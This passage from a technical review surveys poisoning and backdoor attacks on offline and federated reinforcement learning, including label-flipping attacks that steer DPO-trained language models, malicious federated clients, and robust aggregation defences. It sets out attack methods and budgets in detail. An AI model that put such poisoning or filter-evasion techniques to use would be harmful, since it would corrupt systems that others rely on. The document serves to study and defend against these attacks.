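Gong and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the records in four D4RL datasets, three for walking robots and one for simulated driving. They inserted 100,000 or 200,000 false records for each robot and 10,000 for the car. The robots' trigger was a particular combination of three velocity readings, and the car's was a white patch covering less than one per cent of the camera image. The researchers trained nine algorithms on each dataset.

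Without the trigger, the poisoned policies did only 3.4 per cent worse on average than clean ones. The next table shows how much performance fell when the trigger appeared, on a scale from the worst policy to the best clean one.

| Task | Trigger for 20 steps in a row | Trigger for about 20 separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2d | 64.7% | 14.9% |
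| Driving | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Twenty steps are only 2 per cent of a full robot run. Consecutive bad actions do more harm than the same number spread out, probably because the robot has no chance to recover between them.

None of the nine algorithms was immune. Averaged over the four tasks, showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps reduced performance by 49.5 per cent for CQL, 53.0 for IQL, 59.9 for behaviour cloning and 61.9 for TD3-BC. Soft actor-critic lost least, at 44.0 per cent, but it already performed so poorly without the trigger that its performance had little room to fall. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so its large loss shows that the false actions are enough to create this backdoor and that correcting the rewards would not remove it.

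Further training on clean records hardly helped, changing the triggered performance by −0.9 to +8.1 per cent, depending on the task. Two detectors that examine a network's internal activations had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34, where 1 means a detector finds every poisoned observation and raises no false alarms. The white patch was easier to detect than the velocity readings, and one detector scored 1 for the CQL driving policy.

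### Erasing rare behaviour

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a dataset's coverage that leaves the rewards unchanged. A driving log, for example, contains a lot of straight road but few complicated turns. The attacker groups similar states and actions, finds the rarest sequences and alters them slightly to resemble common ones. The learner then has even less evidence about complicated turns.

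To explain why this should matter, Zhou and colleagues extend concentrability from single steps to sequences. If a good policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to choose the right action at each of five steps, it is 32 times as likely to complete the whole sequence. They derive an upper bound on the critic's error that also grows exponentially with the number of steps. But a higher upper bound doesn't mean the error itself is higher. The derivation also assumes that the ratio of action probabilities never exceeds the single-step coefficient, which does not follow from the coefficient's definition.

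In the experiments, the attacker changed one per cent of the data, moving states and actions by no more than 5 per cent of their size. The average return fell by 83 per cent across CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behaviour cloning, on three walking robots and a driving task. It fell by 90 per cent when the attacker grouped the data using features from an agent trained on the clean log. CQL's return on Walker2d dropped from 3,132 to 438.

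Altering the rare sequences did more damage than deleting them, so lost coverage can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the altered records also distort the common patterns.

The other puzzle is that an attacker with access to only one per cent of the log still reduced CQL's return by 70 per cent at a poisoning rate of one per cent. In this experiment the poisoning rate cannot be a share of the whole log, because one setting combines a 5 per cent rate with one per cent access. If it is a share of the accessible part, the attacker caused this drop by changing 100 transitions in every million, each by at most 5 per cent. Such a large effect needs independent confirmation.

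### Spending the budget where it hurts most

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an attacker should divide a fixed budget among the records. They start from the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for one transition. A record with a large error has a strong effect on the critic during training. If $\epsilon_i$ is the size of the change to record $i$, they look for

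$$\max_{\epsilon}\;\sum_i|\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\epsilon_i^2\le C,$$

and the solution makes each change proportional to the record's error. With three records whose errors are 12, 4 and 3 and a budget of 169, changes of 12, 4 and 3 give a total effect of 169. Three equal changes of 7.5 would give 143.

Qiu and colleagues report returns for one robot, Walker2d, averaged over five seeds. The table shows the setting with the largest budget for single records.

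| Learner | Clean | Random noise | Equal changes to high-error records | Proportional changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 929 | 681 | 82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 652 | 522 | 83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 565 | 411 | 85% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,291 | 1,197 | 33% |

Most of the damage came from choosing the right records and the right direction of change. Dividing the budget in proportion to the errors added comparatively little, though it did more damage than equal changes in 27 of 28 comparisons. The seven settings attack more records as the changes get smaller, apparently ranging from one per cent of records with changes of 0.5 to ten per cent with changes of 0.05. With the smallest changes, the losses were only 14 to 28 per cent.

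That is far less than Zhou and colleagues obtained from small changes to one per cent of the data. The two papers may scale their changes differently, but the contrast is another reason to want a replication. Qiu and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the changes evade current detectors, but their experiments include no detection test.

### Flipping preference labels

When language models are trained by offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each record in the log holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the one a person preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without first estimating a reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only flip labels and wants the model to adopt a chosen target policy.

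They analyse log-linear policies, a simple class in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines the probability of each answer. For these policies, flipping a pair's label shifts the training gradient by the same amount whatever the model currently predicts. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer an 80 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for this pair is −0.2 times the difference between the two answers' features, and after a flip it is +0.8 times that difference. The shift is therefore 1 times the difference. It would be the same if the model had started at 60 per cent, with multipliers of −0.4 before the flip and +0.6 after it.

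Each flip therefore adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the gradient, whatever the model's parameters are. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at the target policy. The attacker needs a set $F$ of flips with

$$\sum_{i\in F}v_i=-g^\dagger,$$

because the gradient at the target is then zero and training settles there. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and there may be no such set. Yang and colleagues also prove that at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips are necessary, where β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison. With a gradient of length 2 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least ten.

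One experiment tested two methods of searching for labels to flip, using comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The target was the policy that would result from flipping seven of 50 labels, and the methods had no access to which seven had been chosen. Both found exactly those seven. The trained policy was 0.012 away from the target and 0.224 away from the clean policy. The search can therefore succeed when a solution exists, but this doesn't show that a few flips could give a full-sized language model any behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker also has to know the model's features.

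Unlike control tasks, this setting uses labels with only two values, so an attacker cannot make many tiny changes, and the natural limit to set on an attack is the number of flips. Each comparison is also a single decision, so an error does not spread to earlier steps through a Bellman equation. Earlier theory, as Yang and colleagues report it, suggests that an attacker who adds false comparisons would need many of them, in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

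### How realistic is the access?

All these results come from simulators and benchmark datasets, and the papers assume the attacker has access to the data instead of measuring how often anyone does. That assumption is most plausible for public data. Gong et al. and Zhou et al. consider developers who download a dataset that anyone could have published. The publisher can read and alter the whole dataset, as the policy contrast attack requires. An attacker would need a break-in or an insider to change a hospital's treatment records.

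Attacks that change only rewards are also easier to detect when the rewards can be recomputed from other logged data. The TurtleBot's reward is a formula, so the owner of a log could recompute most rewards from the recorded positions and laser readings and discard the false ones. The sepsis reward depends on measured lactate, which allows a similar check. Reward poisoning is harder to rule out when the reward is a person's judgement, the case Xu and colleagues emphasise, or when the data are preference labels.

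False actions and states can also leave inconsistencies in the data. If a record shows a left turn but the next position lies to the right, a model of the robot's motion could flag it. Zhou and colleagues proposed checks of this kind but did not test them. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to produce its trigger in the real world. An attacker can easily place a sticker in view of a camera, but would need some control over the robot or its sensors to produce a particular set of joint velocities.

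A federation makes an attacker's access to the data easier in one respect, because each client has complete control over its own log. If twenty clients hold equal amounts of data, each controls 5 per cent of the total, compared with the 1 per cent that Zhou and colleagues altered and the 10 per cent that Gong and colleagues replaced. A malicious client cannot see the other logs, so it cannot carry out attacks that need the whole dataset. However, it can also bypass its own log and send the server a false model update.

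## What can a malicious client do that a corrupted dataset cannot?

A corrupted log can affect the shared policy only through the client's own training. In the earlier FedAvg example, client A held a tenth of the data, so when training moved one of its parameters from 0.50 to 0.90, the server's average shifted by only 0.04.

A malicious client can skip the training and send any number. The other two clients contribute 0.42 to the average, so client A can set the result to any value $x$ by sending $(x-0.42)/0.1$. To make the average 0.90, it sends 4.8. Under plain averaging, a small weight therefore doesn't limit the damage, though the attacker has to send a more conspicuous number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, called model replacement, in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning. The attacker scales up its update by roughly the number of clients,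 which it usually has to estimate.

A client can also act repeatedly during training. It receives the latest server model in every round it joins, so it can adjust its next message based on the effect of its last one. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset does so before training begins and cannot react to the outcome.

### What the server and the attacker can see

In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023), the server has access only to the models it receives and the model it makes from them. Each client (an "agent" in the paper) has access to its own data and the model that the server sends out. In a federation, then, only the client itself could run checks that need the log, such as recomputing rewards from logged positions.

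Two later papers give the attacker different knowledge. They are Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, and Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What it changes | Malicious clients in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Its own data and the server's model | Rewards | 1 of 3 or 4 |
| Fang and colleagues, full knowledge | Every client's update and the server's aggregation rule | Updates | 9 of 30 |
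| Fang and colleagues, partial knowledge | The malicious clients' updates and the aggregation rule | Updates | 9 of 30 |
| Zheng and Chen | Its own data, its past updates and the server's model | Updates | 10 of 30 |

The server also cannot easily distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with poor data. An honest robot whose log contains only collisions will send an unusual update, and in Qiao and Yue's tests, honest clients with poor data were enough to spoil the shared policy. Fang and colleagues account for such clients in the guarantee for their defence, which holds only if malicious and unintentionally harmful clients together stay below a limit.

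An attacker can exploit the same resemblance with the mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues included in their benchmark. Malicious clients copy one honest client's update. Three copies give that client four times its proper influence, and each copy is itself an ordinary update. Averaged over the defences, accuracy fell modestly, from 95.1 to 93.7 per cent on handwritten digits and from 71.2 to 65.5 per cent on small colour photographs.

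### False rewards from one agent

In the attack by Ma and colleagues, the attacker controls an agent's surroundings, for instance by buying a device that takes part in the federation and feeding its sensors false signals. They tested false rewards. At each training step, the attacker works out how the agent's objective $J$ depends on each reward and shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers it:

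$$\hat r=r-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_rJ}{\lVert\nabla_rJ\rVert}.$$

The budget ε limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards. The maximum episode length in these tests is usually 300 steps. A budget of 1 spread evenly over that many steps changes each reward by about 0.06.

When agents share a critic as well as an actor, the attacker trains two critics, because training on false rewards would ruin the one it uses to choose those rewards. It trains a private critic on the true rewards to guide the attack, and a public critic on the false rewards to send to the server. This did more damage than using a single critic for both purposes.

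The server took plain averages for 200 rounds. The largest systems that a single attacker with a budget of 1 could harm had three or four agents. When agents used a simple policy-gradient method, which has no critic, the harm was obvious on Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, but slight on the similar Inverted Pendulum task. The attack was more effective against PPO, an actor-critic method. Random changes to the rewards did little against PPO because the honest agents outweighed them.

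One attacker with a budget of 100 harmed a system of 100 agents. Spread evenly over 300 steps, that budget changes each reward by about 5.8, while the normal Cart Pole reward is 1 per step. Anyone inspecting the data would notice such rewards at once, but the server never receives them.

At the smaller budget, the share of attackers mattered more than their number. On Cart Pole, a fixed proportion of attackers remained enough as the system grew from 4 to 100 agents. For one attacker in one round of plain averaging, with a single local training step, Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker with a small enough budget lowers the shared objective, provided the false rewards push the shared policy in a harmful direction. The largest drop their theorem can guarantee shrinks with the square of the number of agents, which is consistent with the experiments.

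Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) added robust federated methods to the comparison in a journal version, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*. They report that the attack consistently lowered performance across environments.

### Turning the combined update

Fang and colleagues think it is often impractical for an attacker to control rewards or environments, so their attacker crafts the updates instead. Its hardest target is FedPG-BR, an aggregation rule that checks the direction and length of each update before averaging. Older attacks had failed against FedPG-BR, including one that distorts each parameter separately and another that moves the combined update as far as possible from what it would have been without the attack.

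Distance is a poor measure of harm, however. Suppose the honest combined update is (3, 4). An attack that changes it to (6, 8) moves it by 5, but the policy still changes in the right direction, only faster. An attack that changes it to (0, 5) moves it by just 3.2 and turns it by 37 degrees. The Normalized attack therefore compares directions. With $g$ for the honest combined update and $\hat g$ for the one after the attack, it maximises

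$$\left\lVert\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}-\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

This is 0 for (6, 8), 0.63 for (0, 5), and 2 for a complete reversal. The attacker searches first for a direction and then for a length, to turn the combined update as far as possible under the server's rule. Over many rounds, the small turns add up and the policy settles on a poor solution.

On Cart Pole, a policy earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up, up to 500. FedPG-BR reached 500 without an attack, 101.4 under the Normalized attack, and 242.6 when the attacker saw only the malicious agents' updates. Hiding the honest updates prevented only about a third of the damage. On a simulated lunar landing, the same attack lowered the reward from 219.3 to −33.3 when the server combined updates by taking the median of each parameter. Starting the attack halfway through training also worked.

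Of the five attacks tested, only the Normalized attack substantially harmed FedPG-BR on all three tasks. Much simpler attacks could harm other aggregation rules. On Inverted Pendulum, the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each parameter, earned a reward of 152.7 when malicious agents acted at random. Plain averaging earned 1,000 without an attack.

Each of these rewards is averaged over only ten test runs, though the largest drops are too big for that to matter much. A more important limit is that the attacker must know the server's aggregation rule, even in the partial-knowledge version. The attack also only lowers general performance and cannot make the policy learn a behaviour the attacker chooses.

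### Choosing when to interfere

Zheng and Chen dropped the requirement that the attacker know the server's rule, and asked in which states an attacker should interfere. A policy is easiest to change where its actions are close to equally likely. If one of two actions has probability $p$, a small change in the network's preference between them changes $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99 per cent.

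Their attacker measures indecision by the entropy of the action probabilities, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and interferes only in states where it exceeds 0.9. With two actions, these are the states where the likelier action has a probability of at most about 68 per cent. The client computes its honest update, adds a push towards a chosen action in those states, and keeps the result within the usual size and range of its own updates.

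The first experiment used FedPG-BR on the lunar landing task. It varied only the choice of states and used the same method to build the false update throughout.

| Where the attacker interfered | Loss of return |
|---|---|
| In every state | 36.7 |
| In 15% of states, chosen at random | 50.0 |
| In 5.7% of states, chosen at random | 92.0 |
| In the most undecided states, about 5.7% | 148.2 |

Interfering in about one state in eighteen did four times as much damage as interfering in all of them. But random interference also did more harm when it was rarer, which the argument about undecided states doesn't explain. In a second comparison, over three versions of the task's dynamics, interfering in undecided states caused an average loss of 218.8, compared with 115.9 for random states. But in one of the three versions, interfering in random states did more damage, 197.9 against 148.2. Timing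 clearly can matter, but three versions are too few to say by how much.

The effect also depended on the server's aggregation rule and the task. On the lunar landing task, the attack lowered the score by 434 points when the server used the median, but under plain averaging the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the clean one. On Acrobot, where the policy swings up a two-part arm, the attack lowered the score by 351 points under plain averaging. The attack also harmed an ensemble of separately trained groups, the defence Fang and colleagues propose, although every group contained malicious clients.

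Zheng and Chen then tried two defences that look for persistent patterns in the updates. The stricter one flagged 97.5 to 98.5 per cent of malicious updates, but it also rejected 22.7 to 31.8 per cent of honest ones. Some damage remained, with a loss of up to 82 points. Their main tests cover only tasks with a few discrete actions. Most offline benchmarks use continuous actions, and exploratory tests with those ran into difficulties.

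### How exposed are the offline methods?

All of these attacks targeted agents that learn online, where a damaged policy also spoils the data that honest agents collect next. Offline logs don't change, so honest clients keep training on sound data, which may limit the harm. But nobody runs the policy during offline training, so a collapse like the one on Cart Pole could go unnoticed until the policy is deployed.

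No published experiment appears to have tested FEDORA, DRPO, FOVA or FORLER with a malicious client. Their formulas allow some inferences, but these are untested.

FEDORA looks the most exposed to a simple lie. A client's weight grows exponentially with $J$, the value that the client itself estimates for its policy, and the server has no log with which to check it. Suppose $n$ clients have equally long logs and equally good policies, and one of them overstates $J$ by $\Delta$. Its weight becomes

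$$w=\frac{e^{\beta\Delta}}{e^{\beta\Delta}+n-1}.$$

The table uses β = 0.1, the setting that Rengarajan and colleagues chose.

| Overstatement of $J$ | Weight among 20 clients | Weight among 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 51% | 2% |
| 50 | 89% | 13% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 96% |

Recruiting more honest clients helps little. To get half the weight, the lying client must overstate $J$ by $\ln(n-1)/\beta$, which is 29 among 20 clients and 69 among 1,000. An overstatement of 50 might not look suspicious. In the earlier Hopper illustration, expert clients had values near 360 and medium clients near 311, so a medium client that added 50 would pass for an expert.

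A large weight also makes a false network harder to spot. A client with one twentieth of the weight must exaggerate its changes about twentyfold to determine the average, while a client with 89 per cent needs to exaggerate them by only about 13 per cent. A check on the size of updates might miss such a small increase.

The other parts of FEDORA could prolong the damage. Honest clients would start the next round with a critic made mostly from the attacker's value estimates. If those estimates are inflated, the optimistic target keeps them high for the rest of the round, and honest clients may permanently reduce their reliance on their own logs. But that reduction is slow, and if the server selects the attacker in only 40 per cent of rounds, as in the main FEDORA experiments, honest clients would have time to repair some of the harm.

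DRPO and FOVA take plain averages, so a client gains nothing by overstating a policy's value. But neither formula limits the size of the parameters a client sends, so both are open to the kind of replacement described at the start of this section. FOVA's vote, which Qiao and colleagues designed to protect clients from poor policies, is another weak point. Each client's critic starts the round as the shared average, so an inflated average could make the vote favour a harmful action, although the penalty on the chosen action would lower its value again.

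FORLER's minimum has the opposite weakness, because a single malicious critic can lower an action's value but cannot raise it. Suppose every honest critic correctly values a left turn at 58, a right turn at 40 and driving straight into the obstacle at −100. The next table shows the values a single malicious critic would have to report to make driving straight look best. Under the mean and the maximum, it can report the correct values for both turns.

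| Combining rule | 3 honest critics | 99 honest critics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Straight on is worth more than 532 | Straight on is worth more than 15,700 |
| Maximum | Straight on is worth more than 58 | Straight on is worth more than 58 |
| Minimum | Both turns are worth less than −100 | Both turns are worth less than −100 |

Averaging the clients' critics dilutes a false value, but taking their maximum or minimum does not. If all of a malicious critic's values lie below all the honest ones, the minimum equals the malicious critic, and the attacker can rank the actions in any order. FEDORA and FOVA do not take a maximum over all clients' critics, so an inflated value is first averaged with the other clients' values. FORLER takes the minimum over all clients' critics, and its server trains the shared policy directly on the result. The server's own log does not correct the critics that clients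 upload.

One advantage of FORLER is that clients upload no actor, so an attacker cannot send a harmful policy directly. Qiao and Yue tested clients with random data and found that they did little harm, but those clients trained honestly, and there is no particular reason to expect a critic trained on random data to undervalue the best actions.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that research on federated learning exaggerates the risk of poisoning. Many papers assume that the attacker controls 20 to 50 per cent of clients, takes part in every round and can read honest clients' updates. In a large deployment, the server selects clients at random. If it picks 10 out of 100 each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four malicious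 clients into a round. Chen and colleagues consider control of 1 to 10 per cent of clients realistic. The main reinforcement learning attacks above used between a quarter and a third of clients.

Another of their calculations is less convincing. They say that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001 per cent chance of happening when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, but that is the chance of picking one particular client five times in a row. If an attacker controlled ten of the 100 clients, the server would pick at least one of them in about two thirds of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13 per cent of the time. Most attacks also do not need consecutive rounds.

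Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, using randomly selected clients that differed in their data, computing power and connections. Several attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong under ideal conditions became erratic. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack stayed effective while three others had much lower success rates. On another tabular dataset, an attack succeeded at one level of poisoning but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still had high success rates on images and text. The tests covered only supervised learning and, despite the paper's title, were run entirely in simulation.

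The same paper lists 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, only three of which have a built-in defence against poisoning. So although attackers in practice may be weaker than those in research papers, the systems they attack are often less protected too.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, every client takes part in every round, an idealisation that Chen and colleagues criticise. The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. But its results weaken one of the objections, because some of the most damaging attacks need no knowledge of other clients. On the colour photographs, sending random noise lowered the average accuracy across defences from 71.2 to 50.3 per cent, and reversing the sign of the update lowered it to 54.2. An attack called "A Little Is Enough", which uses statistics of the honest updates, lowered it only to 70.1. On handwritten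 digits it did about as much damage as reversing the sign, so simple attacks are not always more damaging. Zhang and colleagues found that almost no defence worked well when clients' data differed.

The strength of the realism argument depends on the federation. Zhang and colleagues mention word prediction on Google's phone keyboard as a deployed use of federated learning, and random selection among so many phones gives real protection. Offline reinforcement learning is more likely to involve a few hospitals or a small fleet of robots, all of which may take part in every round. One compromised robot among twenty is 5 per cent of the clients, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues call realistic, and by FEDORA's formula the attack would need no other compromised clients.

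## Can the server filter out malicious updates?

If the server simply averages the clients' updates, one malicious client can set the shared parameters to any value. The server can instead use an aggregation rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. In the invented example below, five clients each send a change to two parameters, and client E is malicious.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
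| Client A | 3 | 3 |
| Client B | 2 | 6 |
| Client C | 2 | 1 |
| Client D | 1 | 3 |
| Client E (malicious) | 100 | 3 |
| Mean of the honest clients | 2 | 3.25 |
| Mean of all five | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.33 | 3 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 3 |

The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean here discards the highest and lowest value of each parameter and averages the other three. The geometric median treats each update as a point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all five, which here is client A's update. Each client's update pulls on that point with the same strength, however far away the update is, so client E would gain nothing by sending 1,000 instead of 100.

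None of these rules work if most participants are malicious, and the trimmed mean also fails if attackers outnumber the values it discards at each end. A malicious minority can still do harm if its updates look ordinary, as in the Normalized attack.

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on simulated motorway driving against attackers who knew everything about the system. The table gives the percentage of tests without a collision. The rule Krum uses only the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

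| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FTI | 12.5 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| MinSum | 10.3 | 13.8 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Adaptive | 14.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 13.7 |

A vehicle that trained alone reached 89.5 per cent, so joining a federation under attack was usually far worse than staying out.

Offline logs also make filtering harder because an unusual update may come from the only client with the relevant experience. In the earlier four-client example, the critics' estimates for a left turn were −2, −2, −2 and 52. Using the median, −2, discards the estimate from the only client that had tried a left turn.

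### FedPG-BR and the server's own runs

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedPG-BR, a method for clients that learn online. In each round, each client sends a policy gradient, an estimate of how to change every parameter to raise the return.

1. The server sends the current policy to all clients.
2. Each client runs this policy in its own copy of the environment and sends back the average gradient from its runs.
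3. The server finds a vector median, an update that lies close to most of the others, and discards updates too far from it.
4. The server averages the remaining gradients.
5. The server runs the policy itself and takes several small training steps, correcting the average gradient as the policy changes.

The filter in step 3 assumes that the gradient from a single run never differs from the true gradient by more than a known amount σ. Two honest updates can then be at most 2σ apart, which sets how much disagreement the server should tolerate. A malicious update within that distance can still go undetected, so the filter works best when honest updates vary little.

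In step 5, the server uses the gradient

$$v=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)-\omega_j\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Big]+\mu,$$

where μ is the filtered average, $\theta_0$ the policy at the start of the round, $\theta_n$ the server's current policy and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_b$ the server's own runs. The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the round began. The weight $\omega_j$ corrects for the fact that the runs come from $\theta_n$ and not from $\theta_0$. In the Cart Pole tests of Fang and colleagues, each client made 16 runs per round and the server made four for each small step. Server runs can matter even without an attack. In the driving tests, they raised the no-collision rate under plain averaging from 82.6 to 100 per cent.

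Fan and colleagues prove that training converges if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. For $K$ clients, a share α of them malicious, the number of runs each client needs to bring the squared length of the gradient below $\epsilon$ is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\Big(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}}+\alpha^{4/3}\Big).$$

With 30 clients, the bracket is about 0.10 if all are honest and 0.30 if nine are malicious, compared with 1 for a client learning alone. Ignoring constants, the attackers triple the number of runs in the bound, but it is still lower than for a client learning alone. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the first term.

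A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training can stall at a poor one. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024) proves convergence to the best policy under standard assumptions. It compares its result with a lower bound on the data each client needs, which is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac1N+\frac{f^2}{N^2}\Big)$$

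for $N$ clients of which $f$ are malicious. Among 100 clients, ten attackers double this amount and 30 multiply it by ten. The full benefit of cooperation therefore survives only while the number of attackers is at most about the square root of the number of clients.

### What could an offline server check?

An offline server cannot carry out step 5, because it has no environment to run the policy in. Step 3 also becomes less reliable. In FedPG-BR, honest clients all run the same policy in copies of the same environment, so their gradients differ only by chance. Offline clients have logs from different behaviour policies, so their updates differ systematically, and longer logs won't remove the difference. If the server tolerates enough disagreement to keep every honest client, an attacker's updates can also deviate further without being filtered out.

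Ma and colleagues propose a defence against their federated reward-poisoning attack, but it has the same problem. It gives each agent credit according to how well its policy performs, and measuring that requires running the policy. Asking clients to estimate their own performance would make the defence vulnerable to false reports, as FEDORA is.

A server with a small trusted log could try off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from runs that another policy produced. One method reweights the logged runs, giving more weight to those in which the behaviour policy acted as the new policy would. Suppose each trusted run contains ten left-or-right choices made by coin toss, and a client's policy always turns left. Only one run in 1,024 would match the client's policy, so a log of 1,000 runs would hold about one that could be used to judge it. Zhou and colleagues could use reweighting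 for their sepsis policies because each history had only five time steps.

The server could instead train a critic on the trusted log to evaluate each policy. This avoids multiplying weights but brings back extrapolation error. TOReL has had mixed results in ranking training settings from a log alone, which shows that such judgements are still uncertain.

A simpler check would compare the clients' critics with a log of trusted transitions. If the log records a reward of −100 for an action that caused a collision, a critic that values the same action at 75 is wrong. But the check exposes false values only in situations the log covers, and an honest client with rare experience may look as suspicious as an attacker. Someone also has to collect the log, though FORLER's server already needs one for training.

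The driving runs can also come from a simulator, as in SecApp, a defence proposed by Zhang and colleagues that bases its simulations on vehicle data. The server discards updates that differ from the majority and averages those close to a central one. However, a simulator accurate enough to judge policies could also be used to train them, which would remove much of the reason for learning offline.

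### One policy per group

Fang and colleagues' defence needs no data or simulator on the server, and nothing in its design prevents using it with fixed logs.

1. The server divides the clients into $K$ separate groups, using a hash of each client's identity.
2. Each group trains its own policy, with any aggregation rule.
3. In use, all $K$ policies propose an action for the current state.
4. If the actions are discrete, the majority decides. If they are continuous, the robot takes their geometric median.

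A malicious client can affect only its own group. It can therefore take at most one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose that, before an attack, the leading action has $V_1$ votes in some state and the runner-up has $V_2$. The first theorem states that the chosen action cannot change if the number of malicious clients is at most

$$\frac{V_1-V_2-t}{2},\quad\text{rounded down,}$$

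where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five groups, a vote of 5–0 tolerates two malicious clients, 4–1 tolerates one, and 3–2 tolerates none.

The second theorem concerns continuous actions. Let $w$ be the largest distance between any group's action and their geometric median before the attack. If $n'$ clients are malicious and $n'$ is less than half the number of groups, the attack can move the final action by at most

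$$\frac{2w(K-n')}{K-2n'}.$$

When steering ranges from −1 to 1 and there are five groups with $w=0.1$, one malicious client can move the steering by at most 0.27 and two by at most 0.6. If the groups differ by up to 0.4, the limit for two malicious clients is 2.4, which is larger than the steering range and so guarantees nothing. Both theorems cover one action in one state, not the total reward of a run.

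In the main tests, nine of 30 clients were malicious and the server used five groups. Under the Normalized attack on Cart Pole, FedPG-BR scored 101.4 with a single policy and the maximum of 500 with the ensemble. When malicious clients acted at random on Inverted Pendulum, the ensemble raised the score under trimmed-mean aggregation from 152.7 to the maximum of 1,000. The ensemble also withstood the attacks when 12 clients were malicious, when there were three or seven groups, and when the clients' rewards differed slightly.

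Plain averaging inside the groups still failed. For continuous actions, combining the groups' choices by a mean or trimmed mean instead of the geometric median also failed.

### Five groups against nine attackers

The theorems do not explain these results. Even when all five groups agree, the vote can certify its result against at most two malicious clients, and the tests had nine. If each group has six clients, a random division puts all nine attackers in just two groups only about once in 6,500 times. Usually, at least four of the five groups contain an attacker. Certifying the result against nine malicious clients would take at least 18 groups, with an average of fewer than two clients each, which would leave little federated training within each group.

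The measured robustness must therefore also come from the rule used inside each group. Under plain averaging, one attacker can control a group, which explains why that version failed. With a robust rule, a group can still learn a good policy even if it contains attackers. In more than 99 per cent of random divisions, at least three of the five groups have an honest majority.

An honest majority can't be the whole explanation, because FedPG-BR failed in a single group of 30 clients, 70 per cent of them honest. Perhaps the damaged policies make their mistakes in different states, so the other groups can outvote them, but Fang and colleagues report no test of this. Zheng and Chen's attack harmed an ensemble in which every group contained malicious clients, so this extra protection isn't dependable.

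Grouping also splits up offline data that is already scarce. If only one robot in twenty has logged left turns, only one group can learn their value, and the other four can outvote it. Each policy also learns from just a fifth of the logs, and the robot has to run five networks instead of one. But the vote and the geometric median work well when policies choose different safe routes. If three policies steer at −1 (full left) and two at +1 (full right), the geometric median is −1, while the mean is −0.2, which steers the robot almost straight into the obstacle.

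### Robust federated Q-learning

Two methods from 2026 come with proofs that the effect of malicious clients vanishes as the honest clients gather more data. Both store the Q-function as a table. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) introduced Robust Fed-Q. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extended it to more realistic data with Robust Async-Fed-Q.

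Clients in both methods leave the shared table unchanged for a long stretch of data. For each state and action, a client averages all the Bellman targets from that stretch and sends the average to the server. The server uses a robust rule to combine the clients' averages, then updates the table once.

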